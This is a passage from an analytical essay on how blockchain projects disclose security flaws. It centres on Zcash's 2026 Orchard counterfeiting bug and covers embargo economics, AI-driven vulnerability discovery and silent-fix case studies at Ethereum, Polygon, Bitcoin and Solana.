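Zcash was trading above $600 on 2 June, while Orchard was publicly frozen, according to Bankless' *Zcash Pauses Orchard Pool for Emergency Fix as ZEC Surges Past $600* (2026). By 11 pm on 4 June, after Shielded Labs had published its post, the price was $409.64. It had fallen 31% in 24 hours, and much of the fall came within five hours of the post, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026). Those figures imply a price of about $594 on the evening of 3 June, so ZODL's announcement earlier that day had done little harm to it.

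The price fell by more than half, from about $630 before the post to a low of about $303 on 5 June. By 8 June it had recovered to $428.67, still about a third below its level before the post, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* (2026).

Wording seems to explain part of the loss. The same flaw got a reassuring description on Wednesday and a frank one on Thursday, and holders lost half their money after the frank one. The technical facts were largely public on 3 June, but most traders did not react until someone put them in plain words.

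But Shielded Labs, unlike ZODL, also disclosed that Hornby had a working demonstration, that the counterfeits would have been undetectable, and that no existing method could settle whether anyone had made some. Traders who sold on 4 June may have been responding to those facts rather than to the tone. The post also said that an AI model had helped find the flaw a day after the model was released, which gave people a reason to expect more flaws. One commenter on the post thought that counterfeiting had probably not happened and that traders were really worried about the next bug.

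The order of the announcements may also have affected the price. Readers learned on 3 June that the matter was closed and on 4 June that it was not, and some may have valued the coin less because of the contrast alone. If ZODL and Shielded Labs had published one frank statement together, the price might have fallen less, or it might have fallen a day sooner, but this can't be tested. Some sellers may also have been following others, such as Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the trading platform BitMEX, who announced that he had sold all his Zcash.

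Even the size of the loss depends on the dates chosen, because the coin had been rising before the announcement and fell from a high point. Such falls can also have other causes. In the 2018 case, Zcash's total value fell from more than $1 billion to $150 million between the discovery and the announcement because the whole cryptocurrency market was collapsing. Almost nobody knew about the flaw during that time.

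Like the price, the share of all Zcash held in shielded pools fell, from 31.0% to 26.3% over the second quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026). That quarter includes two months before the disclosure, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

### Who knew in advance

Gizmodo reported that the incident drew sharp commentary. An obvious objection is that a few developers agreed with mining pools and exchanges to freeze part of the currency, giving holders no say and almost no warning.

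Swihart said the freeze was meant to reduce the risk of an attack without revealing the full scope of the problem before it was responsible to do so. He also said that ZODL had answered requests for code reviews from pools and exchanges, so that they could check the team's integrity for themselves. ZODL stressed that each miner and operator had been free to refuse the upgrade. Böhme, Eckey and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosures in Cryptocurrencies* that no single party in a decentralised system has the authority to push an update, so the developers had to ask others to adopt it.

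Miners' consent was better informed in 2026 than in 2018. Miners who installed Sapling did not know that it contained a repair. In 2026 they knew that they were installing an urgent security fix, even if they did not know what it fixed, and some of them asked questions first. The secret was also kept for days instead of months.

Swihart's explanation does not cover trading. From 31 May, some miners and exchanges knew that an emergency was under way, while the price was near or above $600 and some holders could not move their coins. Neither ZODL nor Shielded Labs mentioned any rule against trading by those who knew. Holders therefore had only the good character of the people involved to rely on, which is awkward for a currency whose users chose it partly to avoid trusting institutions. None of this is evidence that anyone sold early.

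### What Ironwood proves

On 6 June, two days after the Shielded Labs post, ZODL and four other organisations proposed an upgrade called Ironwood, which took effect on 28 July. Each of its three parts addresses a different question.

Orchard no longer accepts deposits or allows internal transfers, so owners who want to use coins held there must move them to a new pool, also called Ironwood. A forger can no longer spend counterfeit coins inside Orchard.

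The turnstile then limits what comes out. It already existed, but while coins could still flow in, new deposits could have covered a shortfall indefinitely. Now that deposits are closed, the public balance can only go down. This protection depends on the turnstile working, and from August 2024 until April 2026 a bug in zcashd could have disabled it in that program. Jayu and colleagues reported that nobody had used the bug to break the turnstile's rule, and that Zebra, the other program, would have rejected any block that broke it, which would have publicly split the network.

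The new pool also comes with a machine-checked proof. In formal verification, mathematicians state a system's rules precisely and prove that they make certain failures impossible, and a computer checks each step. Ironwood's developers set out to prove that nobody could create undetectable counterfeits in the new pool. They used AI to do in weeks what had once taken years, The Block reported on 7 July in *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026).

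Bowe said that the work had eliminated every source of undetectable counterfeiting from the new protocol, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*. In the developers' own user guide, *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?*, ZODL is more careful, explaining that the proof covers the design but not every line of the code, and that it depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. Auditors reviewed the rest in the ordinary way. Ironwood's proof and audits give far more assurance than Orchard had in 2022, but they provide no evidence of what happened in Orchard during the four years when the check was faulty.

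### What an emptying pool can reveal

Only coins leaving Orchard can provide evidence of whether anyone used the flaw. An article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC argued that if nobody tried to withdraw excess coins, that would be strong evidence that the flaw had not been used, because anyone with counterfeits would hurry to move them out before the genuine owners had finished withdrawing.

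A forger who hurried would succeed, though, and nobody would notice. In the example above, suppose that the forger withdraws all 200,000 counterfeits in the first week, when genuine owners have taken out 1,000,000 coins. The public balance is now 2,800,000, and the owners who remain believe that they have 3,000,000. At any moment:

genuine coins still inside = public balance + forged coins that have already left

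Outsiders can see only the public balance, so they can't work out either of the other two numbers. The turnstile blocks a withdrawal only when it exceeds the balance left in the pool. Counterfeiting would therefore come to light only once the pool was nearly empty and an honest owner's withdrawal failed.

It might never come. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that Orchard will never empty completely because of lost keys. Suppose that the balance in the example settles at 150,000 coins and stays there for years. Owners may have lost the keys to 150,000 coins and nobody forged any, or they may have lost the keys to 350,000 while the forger withdrew 200,000 forged coins. The public record is the same in both cases. Even if there was a forger, every owner who still has a key gets paid, and the forger's gain comes from everyone who holds Zcash, because more coins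 are in use than there would otherwise have been. A shortfall appears only if the forged coins outnumber the lost ones.

If the Orchard pool is short, the loss falls on whoever leaves last, as Galaxy Research points out. ZODL tells users not to worry about the unmoved balance, since the protocol protects the supply however many coins have migrated. This is correct for the supply as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that each remaining owner in Orchard will be paid. ZODL's guide to Ironwood says that genuine coins will cross and any counterfeits will be stranded, but this assumes that the genuine owners leave before the forger does.

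Galaxy Research also noticed that owners who care about privacy have a reason to wait before moving their coins to Ironwood. Coins in a shielded pool are hidden among the other coins there, and Ironwood held few at first. The network also publishes the amount that crosses between the pools, though not who moved it. Owners who fear a shortfall, however, will want to move early.

About 370,000 coins, a tenth of the balance, left Orchard in the first two days. Nobody has reported a shortfall. With roughly 3.29 million coins still inside, the turnstile would have stopped only someone who tried to withdraw more than that at once, so the fact that it had not blocked a withdrawal by then was no reassurance. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, searched the public records for signs of a theft. It concluded that no theft large enough to move the market had happened, but it could not rule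 out a small one, or one whose proceeds the forger had not yet spent.

Judging by the older pools, the wait will probably be long. Sprout, where Gabizon found the flaw in 2018, still contains coins almost eight years after Sapling replaced it.

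## How long to keep a flaw secret

Zcash kept one flaw secret for eleven months in 2018 and another for a few days in 2026, and both delays gave miners and node operators time to install a repair. But each day of secrecy also gives others a chance to find the flaw or hear of it through a leak, and gives any attacker who already knows about it another day to use it.

### What another day costs

Suppose that an attacker who has the flaw takes h dollars a day until the announcement. Let q be the probability that an attacker already had the flaw when its honest finder reported it, after allowing for any search for past exploitation. Let r be the daily chance that a new attacker gets hold of it, through rediscovery or a leak. Finally, let D(T) be the damage that follows an announcement on day T, including attacks on systems that nobody has repaired yet and the cost of any run. D usually shrinks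 as T grows, because more operators have installed the repair. The expected loss from an embargo of T days is then:

L(T) = h × [qT + (1 − q)N(T)] + D(T)

N(T) is the average number of days a newcomer would know about the flaw before it is announced, if the embargo lasts T days. For short embargoes it is roughly rT²/2, where r is the daily chance that a newcomer finds the flaw. If r is 0.1% and the embargo lasts 60 days, N is about 1.8 days.

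The risk that new attackers will find the flaw starts near zero and grows, so a short embargo adds little of it. An attacker who already has the flaw can cause the full daily loss, h, from the first day. If h is $1 million and q is 5%, the expected loss from silence is $50,000 a day even if nobody else could ever find the flaw. If a search that would detect 95% of past exploitation finds none, q falls to 0.26% and the expected loss to $2,600 a day. Developers who can run such a search quickly should therefore do it before they set a disclosure date. One more day of silence is worthwhile only if it lowers D by more than h times the probability that some attacker has the flaw by then.

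When exploitation leaves visible traces, developers can watch for them during the embargo and go public at the first sign, so an attacker has perhaps a day to use the flaw instead of the rest of the embargo. The seven-day limits at Google and Anthropic work this way. If exploitation leaves no trace, developers can't detect it, and an attacker can keep using the flaw until the planned announcement.

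Some losses, however, happen all at once. Thieves drained 594 bitcoins in 25 minutes through a flaw in the Coldcard, a device for storing Bitcoin keys, according to AiSeek's *Bitcoin Core Alters Bug Disclosure Policy as AI Audits Surface 4,962 Findings* (2026), an automated summary of news reports. A daily figure means little for a theft like that, which the victims soon notice. A daily figure suits a forger who sells coins slowly or a spy who reads a bank's messages for years, but q is also hardest to estimate in those cases.

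In the expression, the danger also ends when the flaw is announced. In practice, an installed repair stops new exploitation whether or not anyone has announced the flaw. After that, secrecy mainly harms people who buy, sell or hold the asset without knowing about the flaw. Zcash's holders were in that position for the last 100 days of the 2018 embargo.

### Deadlines and the people who write repairs

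So far this section has treated the speed of the repair as constant. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu let it vary in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), which models the choices of a public body and a software company. The public body sets a protected period, after which it will publish the flaw, and the company then decides when to release its repair. The company bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the repair later than would be best for society as a whole. The public body can speed up the repair by shortening the period, because the company does not want the flaw to become public while its customers have no repair.

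Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better repair. When some users can protect themselves by other means, the public body can shorten the period further, but their self-protection can leave other users worse off and sometimes raises the total harm. Depositors who protect themselves by withdrawing their money can cause the same problem, because the first to leave a bank are safe partly at the expense of those who stay.

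Threatening to publish a flaw works on a company that is slow to fix it. On a blockchain, the delay often comes from having to persuade thousands of strangers to install new software, and a private deadline cannot hurry people who have not heard of the flaw. Developers who own the coin have their own reason to repair the flaw quickly but less reason to announce it afterwards, so a deadline may be more useful for forcing the announcement than the repair.

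### Rediscovery before AI

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND, used a private collection of more than 200 working attacks on flaws that were not public when the collectors acquired them. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws outsiders had since found and made public, and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year.

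For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports in records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from the Firefox and Chrome browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that in 15% to 20% of cases, at least two people independently found the same flaw within a year. For Android, the share was already about 20% after 90 days.

The designs of the two studies help explain the gap. Collectors who want an attack to keep working prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, and Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public. Browsers and phones attract many researchers who search the same code, often for rewards. Neither team could observe attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret.

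The table shows the chance of at least one rediscovery during an embargo, calculated from these rates and assuming each stays constant. The last column uses a hypothetical, much higher rate for comparison.

| Length of embargo | 5.7% a year | 20% a year | 20% a month (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 2.7% | 28% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 5.4% | 48% |

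These are the chances that anyone finds the flaw, and most people who report duplicates are honest. If one rediscovery in ten is by an attacker, the 48% chance that someone finds the flaw becomes about a 6% chance that an attacker does.

The rediscovery rate also determines whether the greater concern is that an attacker already has the flaw or that one will find it later. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker already has it, new discoverers would take about 320 days to add another 5% at RAND's rate, but only one week at 20% a month. Both times assume the worst case, in which every new discoverer is hostile. In 2017, then, the possibility that an attacker already had the flaw was a far better reason to hurry than the risk of rediscovery.

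### Rediscovery with AI

No study designed like those of 2017 has yet measured the new rate of rediscovery, but two flaws in Bitcoin Core, the program that most Bitcoin nodes run, give a sense of the change. In May 2022, Niklas Gögge reported a flaw that could fill a node's disk, and Eugene Siegel independently found it 34 months later, in March 2025, according to the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2025). On 8 July 2026, Project Loupe, an AI scanner run by the Bitcoin developer Elias Rohrer, found a flaw that let one computer stall a node for more than a dozen seconds at a time. Another developer independently reported it 27 days later, on 4 August, according to the Korean journalist 채 (2026) in *AI 보안 연구 쏟아지는 거짓 양성*.

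Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the gap in the first pair was possible only because the flaw went unrepaired for three years. But 채 adds that Loupe was the first to find three earlier Bitcoin Core flaws, some of which other researchers then reported.

People who maintain other software describe the same pattern. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list, that it was tempting to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable and to stop using embargoes. Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, replied that he was increasingly doing so already, and Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat, a software company, supported the idea, citing the duplicate reports his company was seeing. By May, Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle wrote that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system seemed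 to agree. These are the impressions of experienced people handling very many reports. Flaws that only one person found would stand out less, so the impressions probably overstate how often more than one person finds the same flaw.

According to *AI Model Discovers Thousands of Vulnerabilities Unseen by Human Auditors* (Miller, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged over 23,000 potential flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and outside firms had confirmed 1,726 of them by late May 2026. The rest may be false alarms, or reviewers may not have checked them yet.

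Attackers have also become quicker to exploit a flaw once it is announced. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that the average time attackers took to exploit a newly repaired flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before most of today's AI tools existed.

Faster rediscovery favors an earlier announcement because it makes each day of silence riskier. Faster attacks favor a later one because they raise D, as more of the systems still unrepaired on the day of the announcement will be attacked before their operators act. Developers can ease both problems only by getting repairs installed sooner.

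### Bitcoin Core's October 2026 policy

Bitcoin Core used to keep flaws secret for long periods. It had no formal disclosure policy until July 2024, when Antoine Poinsot, one of its developers, admitted that the project had done a poor job of disclosing serious bugs. As a result, many users believed the software never had any, a belief he called dangerous.

Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories* describes the project's disclosure policy as of September 2026. The developers disclosed a low-severity flaw two weeks after releasing a major version that fixed it. They disclosed medium- and high-severity flaws two weeks after the last affected version went out of support, about a year after the fix first appeared. Two weeks before each disclosure, they announced how many flaws they would disclose and how severe those flaws were.

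Bitcoin Core took 549 days to disclose one flaw. Cory Fields, who had reported the Bitcoin Cash flaw in 2018, reported on 2 November 2024 that a miner could crash other people's nodes. The repair reached users in April 2025, but the last affected version stayed in support until 19 April 2026, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high severity memory bug months before public disclosure*. The project told the public on 5 May 2026, in Goegge (2026), *Public disclosure of one high severity Bitcoin Core advisory (CVE-2024-52911)*. The chance of rediscovery during an embargo of that length is about 8% at RAND's rate and about 98% at 20% a month.

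Around the beginning of August, 16 volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team ran AI models over 390 Bitcoin wallets, code libraries and other projects. In about a day they filed 4,962 findings and rated 85 of them critical and 635 high, according to Unchained's *Volunteer Red Team Says AI Audit Turned Up 85 Critical Bugs*. ThreatCluster's *AI Security Sprint Uncovers 6,700 Issues in Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2026) reported that after 55 hours the total was 6,700 findings in 425 projects, at a cost of $10,000 to $20,000. That is roughly $24 to $47 a project, which many thieves could afford. The volunteers did not publish a false positive rate, so it is unknown how many of the 6,700 findings were real.

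The developers changed their policy on 22 October. They can now label a reported flaw "easily discoverable", for instance because a simple request to a language model would find it. They then add the repair to every version still in support and publish an advisory as soon as the corrected releases are ready. According to AiSeek, the developers reason that an embargo gives almost no protection when anyone can find the flaw, and mostly delays the repair's release. Poinsot also pointed out that language models make it easier for outsiders to notice an unannounced repair.

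Some developers wanted more discretion. Antoine Riard argued for keeping the option to release a fix without an advisory and to decide case by case how much detail to withhold. Poinsot answered that a vague warning could cause panic and push people into hasty, unnecessary upgrades.

According to the index of the *Bitcoin Development Mailinglist*, the developers used the new procedure on 28 October. They announced four releases that afternoon and sent three advisories for flaws that were easy to find within three hours. Daodu (2026) explained in *Bitcoin News* that the three bugs could crash nodes but had never put holders' coins at risk.

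The flaw that Loupe found in July was a slower test of the policy. According to *Bitcoin Core Node-Stall Bug Leaves 29.x Users Without a Fix* (Chowdhary, 2026), the repair entered the public code on 6 August and version 32.1 on 27 October. Corrected releases of the two older supported lines came out with the advisory on 20 November. That was 135 days after the first report, although only the last 29 fell under the new policy. For the 106 days before the advisory, anyone who read the code closely could have noticed the repair. People running version 29, which went out of support on 27 October, got no corrected release and had to move to a newer version.

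The policy therefore ends the wait that used to follow a release, but developers still keep flaws secret while they prepare releases. Labelling a flaw correctly may also be hard, because almost any error looks obvious to someone who has just been shown it. Developers could check a label by giving several public models the old code and a simple request, with no hint of where to look, and counting how often the models find the flaw, which would at least replace a guess about r with a measurement.

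All four flaws affected how nodes ran and could not be used to steal or create coins, so advisories about them gave holders little reason to sell. The September policy left critical flaws, including any that would let someone steal coins or create extra ones, to be handled ad hoc. Bitcoin Core's experience is therefore of little help in deciding how long to keep a flaw like Zcash's secret.

### Deadlines at the AI companies

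Three of the companies that build the strongest AI models also use them to look for flaws in other people's software, and they have different rules for how long to keep those flaws secret.

| | Google (Project Zero) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | Open-ended by default, under its June 2025 policy |
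| Main basis for the limit | How likely others are to find the flaw | Severity, within limits shortened because of rediscovery | Judgement in each case |
| Slow repairs | Rare exceptions, as for Spectre and Meltdown | Longer schedules for technical standards and critical infrastructure | No fixed limit to extend |

OpenAI's 2025 approach gives the people repairing the software the most leeway, and its later five-stage plan focuses on who is told first. But the policy sets no deadline, so nothing in it pushes a reluctant company to act. Arora, Telang and Xu's protected period is meant to solve this problem.

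Google and Anthropic disagree about whether severity should shorten the embargo. In the expression above, severity raises h, which favours a shorter embargo. But a more severe flaw also does more damage to those who have not installed the repair by the day of the announcement, so D rises too. If both rise in proportion, severity does not affect the best date, which then depends on q, r and the speed of repair. This supports Silvanovich's position at Project Zero. Anthropic's rule makes more sense when operators install urgent repairs faster than ordinary ones, so that D falls sooner for serious flaws. In finance, a severe flaw can also start a run, and waiting may not reduce that part of D.

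In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial of publishing, within a week of each report, the name of the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Big Sleep, an AI system that Google built to find flaws, joined the trial. For a web browser, this is a harmless way to warn the companies that will have to pass on the fix. If the notice were about a bank or a coin, holders would learn that something was wrong but might have to wait up to 90 days to find out what.

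Unlike other finders, AI companies also know when their next model will come out. If only an unreleased model can find a flaw, others are less likely to rediscover it until a comparable model reaches the public, although another laboratory may already have one. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the encryption weaknesses that they announced in December 2026. For flaws that only an unreleased model can find, a disclosure date tied to the next release would make more sense than a fixed number of days. Hornby, by contrast, used Opus 4.8 on Orchard when an attacker could already have bought access to the model.

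### Has AI made embargoes pointless?

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, makes the best-known case that embargoes matter far less than they did. Researchers who reported flaws privately once gave maintainers two scarce things, the discovery and their silence about it. Valsorda argues that neither is scarce now, because language models are as good as almost any security researcher and attackers can run them too. Keeping a report confidential therefore hides little, and the hard part for both attackers and defenders is working out which findings are real.

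An embargo still has some value for as long as attackers need to sort through their own findings. An attacker who scanned the 390 Bitcoin projects would have had thousands of findings, and an advisory would show which one to use. This advantage may not last, because software can do some of the sorting. Loupe reports a finding only if it has a working test that demonstrates the flaw, and an attacker could apply the same filter.

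Flaws also differ in how easily models find them. zkSecurity scanned several open-source projects with a language model and a simple prompt, and again with instructions from its own experts. It then ran its specialised tool, zkao, on the important projects where the models had found real flaws. In most cases zkao found all of those flaws, plus some that were more complex and more severe. zkSecurity built zkao, so it has an interest in that result. If the result holds up, the worst flaws are often the ones a casual attacker is least likely to find with a simple prompt, and an embargo still gives developers time to fix them. But well-funded attackers can build specialised tools too.

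AI also speeds up repairs, which makes a short embargo more useful. In the first week of a project with OpenAI, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 open-source projects, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Zcash's repair took about four days. Even if the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw is 20% a month, it is only 3% over a four-day embargo. But maintainers, whom Trail of Bits describes as already stretched, still have to check what the models produce, and node operators have to install the fix. The stalling flaw in Bitcoin Core took 29 days to repair, and the fix took another 106 days to reach every supported version.

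Poinsot acknowledged that repairs released under Bitcoin Core's faster procedure will get less testing. A faulty repair to blockchain software can split the network as well as crash a program. One of the project's examples of a critical flaw is an accidental split in which older software rejected a block that newer software accepted.

Suppose a repair is ready on day 30 and has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost $50 million. Another week of testing would halve that chance, saving $500,000 on average. As before, an attacker who has the flaw takes $1 million a day, and there is a 5% chance that one had it from the start. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, the extra week of secrecy costs about $390,000, so the testing is worthwhile. If attackers rediscover the flaw at 20% a month, the same week costs about $1.8 million, and the developers should release the repair without the extra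 testing. If they can switch off the faulty part first, as Zcash's developers did when they froze Orchard, they can avoid the choice, because a thief can take nothing more while they finish testing.

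## Fixing a flaw before the public is told

Developers of open software can't repair a flaw in private, because they have to publish the corrected code and get people to install it. Until enough people have installed it, the developers have a reason to hide what it is for. There are four common ways of doing this. A silent fix goes out as routine maintenance. An unexplained urgent fix comes with a request to install it at once. In a partial disclosure, developers give a true reason for the fix but leave out the worst part. In private coordination, they contact chosen operators before telling everyone else. Developers often combine these methods, as Zcash's did in 2026 when they contacted miners privately and then published an urgent release that mentioned only "a security issue".

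### Why any fix is a hint

Anyone can compare a fix in open code with the version it replaces and see roughly where the flaw was. The developers of Bitcoin Unlimited, a rival program to Bitcoin Core, ran this risk when they fixed a bug in early 2017, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Details*. Skilled readers can quickly find a flaw from a code change. In 2018, Fields noticed an odd-looking change in Bitcoin Cash's public code and needed less than ten minutes to find the flaw it had introduced.

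Developers who release a silent fix hope nobody will notice it among the other changes. If they call the release urgent, attackers know something in it is worth studying. A partial disclosure gives a reason for the change, so fewer readers look for another. Developers can also coordinate privately to get the fix onto the most important computers before the code is public.

Developers who hide a fix from attackers also hide it from reviewers and from the operators who need to install it. Bitcoin's developers took 549 days to disclose one flaw, which one of them had repaired by adding what Bitcoin Core (2026) later called a "covert fix" to a change already under public review. According to The Block, the change's title, "Improve parallel script validation error debug logging", was meant to avoid alerting attackers. Reviewers who don't know that a change repairs a flaw are unlikely to test whether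 it does. By one estimate, 43% of Bitcoin nodes might still have been running older versions when the flaw was disclosed, and until then nobody had given their operators a particular reason to upgrade.

### Ethereum's silent fix

Most Ethereum nodes in 2020 ran a program called Geth. On 15 July, John Youngseok Yang reported that recent versions broke one of the network's agreed rules and could therefore compute a different result for a transaction than other programs did. Five days later the developers released a corrected version without mentioning the flaw. Its results matched those of the other programs, but not those of earlier Geth versions released since November 2019. A transaction that triggered the flaw could now produce different results for operators who had upgraded and those who had not.

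That happened on 11 November. CoinDesk (2020) reported that Optimism, a project that builds on Ethereum, said it had triggered the bug on purpose, apparently as a test. Infura, a company that connects many applications to Ethereum, was running an old version and ended up on the wrong side of the split. Services including the wallet MetaMask and the exchange Binance halted, according to CoinDesk. The developers had kept the flaw secret for 114 days after the fix. A split is easy to see, so nobody had to wonder whether someone had quietly used the flaw before then.

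Nikita Zhavoronkov of Blockchair, a company that indexes blockchains, called the change "technically an unannounced hard fork". Péter Szilágyi, who led the Geth team, replied that the developers had only restored a rule that the community had adopted three years earlier. Writing as karalabe (2020), in *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem*, he argued that operators take weeks or months to install even a scheduled upgrade, and that a warning would have invited an attack before they finished. Most nodes had upgraded by November and the network survived, so he still thought the team had been right to stay silent.

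Other developers answered him in the comments. Dankrad Feist, who largely agreed with the strategy, suggested that the team could have labelled a later release critical a week or two after the fix, so that everyone would upgrade without the label pointing to the release that contained the repair. Greg Maxwell, a long-time Bitcoin developer, said that Bitcoin's developers make a dangerous transaction harmless to old versions before they change the rule. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, replied that nobody can safely tell in advance which Ethereum transactions would trigger such a bug. A Zcash developer said that each version of zcashd shuts itself down about 16 weeks after release, so its developers know when the last faulty copy will stop running.

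Geth's developers wrote down a policy that month. According to Geth's *Vulnerability disclosure*, they may still silently fix flaws that threaten the whole network. Four to eight weeks after such a release, they will admit that it contained a security fix, and they will publish the details four to eight weeks after that. For the 2020 flaw, this would have meant an admission by 14 September and full details by 9 November, two days before the split. Infura would have had at least eight weeks' warning, but so would anyone who wanted to cause the split, and an attacker might have chosen a more damaging moment than Optimism did.

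### Polygon's emergency upgrade

Polygon is a separate blockchain with close ties to Ethereum. At 10:11 UTC on 3 December 2021, a researcher reported a flaw that put tokens worth about $24 billion at risk. The researcher reported it through Immunefi, a company that runs reward schemes for people who find flaws. Polygon's developers sent a fix to the operators of their test network that evening. At 21:08 the next day, they asked the validators of the main network to install an "Emergency Bor Upgrade for Mainnet", and more than 90% had done so by 07:27 on 5 December.

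Starting at 13:46 on 4 December, before the main network's validators had heard anything, a thief used the flaw to take 801,601 MATIC, Polygon's coin, then worth more than $2 million. The repaired code had been on the test network for about 17 hours. This doesn't show that the thief learned of the flaw there, because the code was already open for anyone to study. But the test network's validators, who had no real money to protect, received the repair a day before the main network's validators. Polygon had reason to test the repair first, but the delay left time for the theft.

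Polygon explained the upgrade and the theft on 29 December, 24 days after the repair. *All You Need to Know About the Recent Network Upgrade* (2021) cited Geth's practice of silent patches as the reason Polygon had said so little at first. But Polygon's flaw let someone steal, whereas the example flaws in Geth's policy cause splits and outages. By 5 December, exploitation had been confirmed, most of the network was safe, and people were still buying MATIC without knowing about the flaw or the theft.

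Polygon wrote that there had been "no material harm to the protocol and its end-users", which is defensible for users only because its foundation covered the theft. CoinDesk (2021) reported that validators complained about the secrecy in Polygon's chat channel and that the sudden upgrade had knocked some of them offline. Polygon paid the two researchers who reported the flaw about $3.46 million, more than the thief took.

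### Bitcoin's partial disclosure

In September 2018, Bitcoin Core's developers announced only the less serious part of a flaw. On the afternoon of 17 September, an anonymous reporter told them that a miner could crash other people's nodes. Less than three hours later Matt Corallo, one of the developers, realised that on newer versions a miner could also create bitcoins from nothing. The same fix solved both problems. The reporter later came forward as awemany, a developer of Bitcoin Unlimited, which by then was a program for the rival currency Bitcoin Cash.

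The developers published the fix that night with a test that demonstrated only the crash. Bitcoinist reported that in the next day's release notes they described a "denial-of-service vulnerability", a flaw that can knock computers offline. Wuille (2018), in *Bitcoin Core update notice*, gave the flaw's catalogue number without describing the flaw, and urged everyone to upgrade as soon as possible. The developers planned to reveal the rest once enough people had upgraded.

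On 20 September, Bitcoin Core's developers lost control of when the flaw would become public. Someone described its full severity on a public forum, and the claim kept spreading after its author withdrew it. According to Bitcoin Optech, several developers had worked out the danger from the fix. That evening David Jaenson, who had discovered it independently, reported it to the project. Bitcoin Core's developers published a full account the same day in *Full disclosure* (2018). They estimated that more than half of Bitcoin's mining power had upgraded by then.

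They also said they knew of no attempt to exploit the flaw. This was stronger evidence than a similar statement about Zcash would have been, because Bitcoin's ledger shows every amount and seven developers had watched for attempts around the clock during the three days of partial secrecy. An attacker would also have had to be a miner willing to risk a block reward of about $80,000 on a block that the rest of the network would probably reject.

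Even some people who knew the flaw's full severity criticised the approach. Bitcoin Magazine reported rumours that some had leaked the full severity, and warned that smaller currencies built on Bitcoin's code might still be vulnerable when it became public. Maxwell defended the announcement two years later in his reply to Szilágyi. He pointed out that Bitcoin's developers had openly disclosed a lesser version of the problem and made clear that everybody needed the fix, which Geth's developers had not done.

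### Solana's private calls

On Solana, validators' votes on new blocks are weighted by the coins deposited with them. Once validators with two thirds of the deposits have installed a repair, the network will refuse forged transactions whatever the others do. Solana's developers can therefore protect the network by contacting the larger validators directly. In August 2024 they coordinated in private for three days, and called on the remaining validators to install the repair only after reaching that threshold, according to The Defiant.

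In April 2025, Solana's developers again fixed a flaw before telling the public about it. A researcher called LonelySloth had reported the flaw in the program that checks proofs for Solana's confidential tokens, which hide the amounts that people transfer. An attacker could have used it to create unlimited tokens or withdraw them from any account. According to Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, developers began contacting validators at about 18:00 UTC on 17 April, realised five hours later that they needed a second repair, and reached the threshold at about 20:00 the next day. They announced the repair in a public chat channel an hour later, but the public did not learn what it was for until May.

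The Solana Foundation said that there was no known exploit and that all funds were safe. It did not describe any search for past exploitation, and forged tokens would be harder to notice in a feature that hides amounts.

After the 2024 repair, The Defiant asked how 70% of the validators on a decentralised network could install a secret fix within minutes. An engineer at Anza, which develops Solana's software, defended the quiet coordination. Blockworks' *Solana says zero-knowledge proofs were root of mid-April bug* concluded that it was hard to see a better option in the 2025 case, since no users had lost money.

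Solana's developers found one two months later, when someone reported another flaw in the same program. On 11 June they switched off confidential transfers, and on 13 June they publicly asked operators to upgrade, according to the Solana Foundation (2025). Because the feature was already off, an attacker who studied the repair would have gained nothing, as with the freezing of Orchard. But people who relied on confidential transfers had to do without them, and the approach required a small group of key holders to have the power to switch off a feature for everyone. Many blockchain users dislike that power as much as they dislike secret repairs.

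The private approach remains controversial. On 10 January 2026, Solana's status account asked validators to urgently install "a critical set of patches" without explaining them. Supporters of rival blockchains again accused Solana of being centralised, according to SolanaFloor's *Rivals Criticize Solana for Another Secret Emergency Network Update*.

### The argument for misleading people briefly

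Developers who understate a flaw, as Bitcoin's did, can argue in their defense that the full truth would help attackers, that users only need to be told to upgrade, and that the developers will reveal the truth soon.

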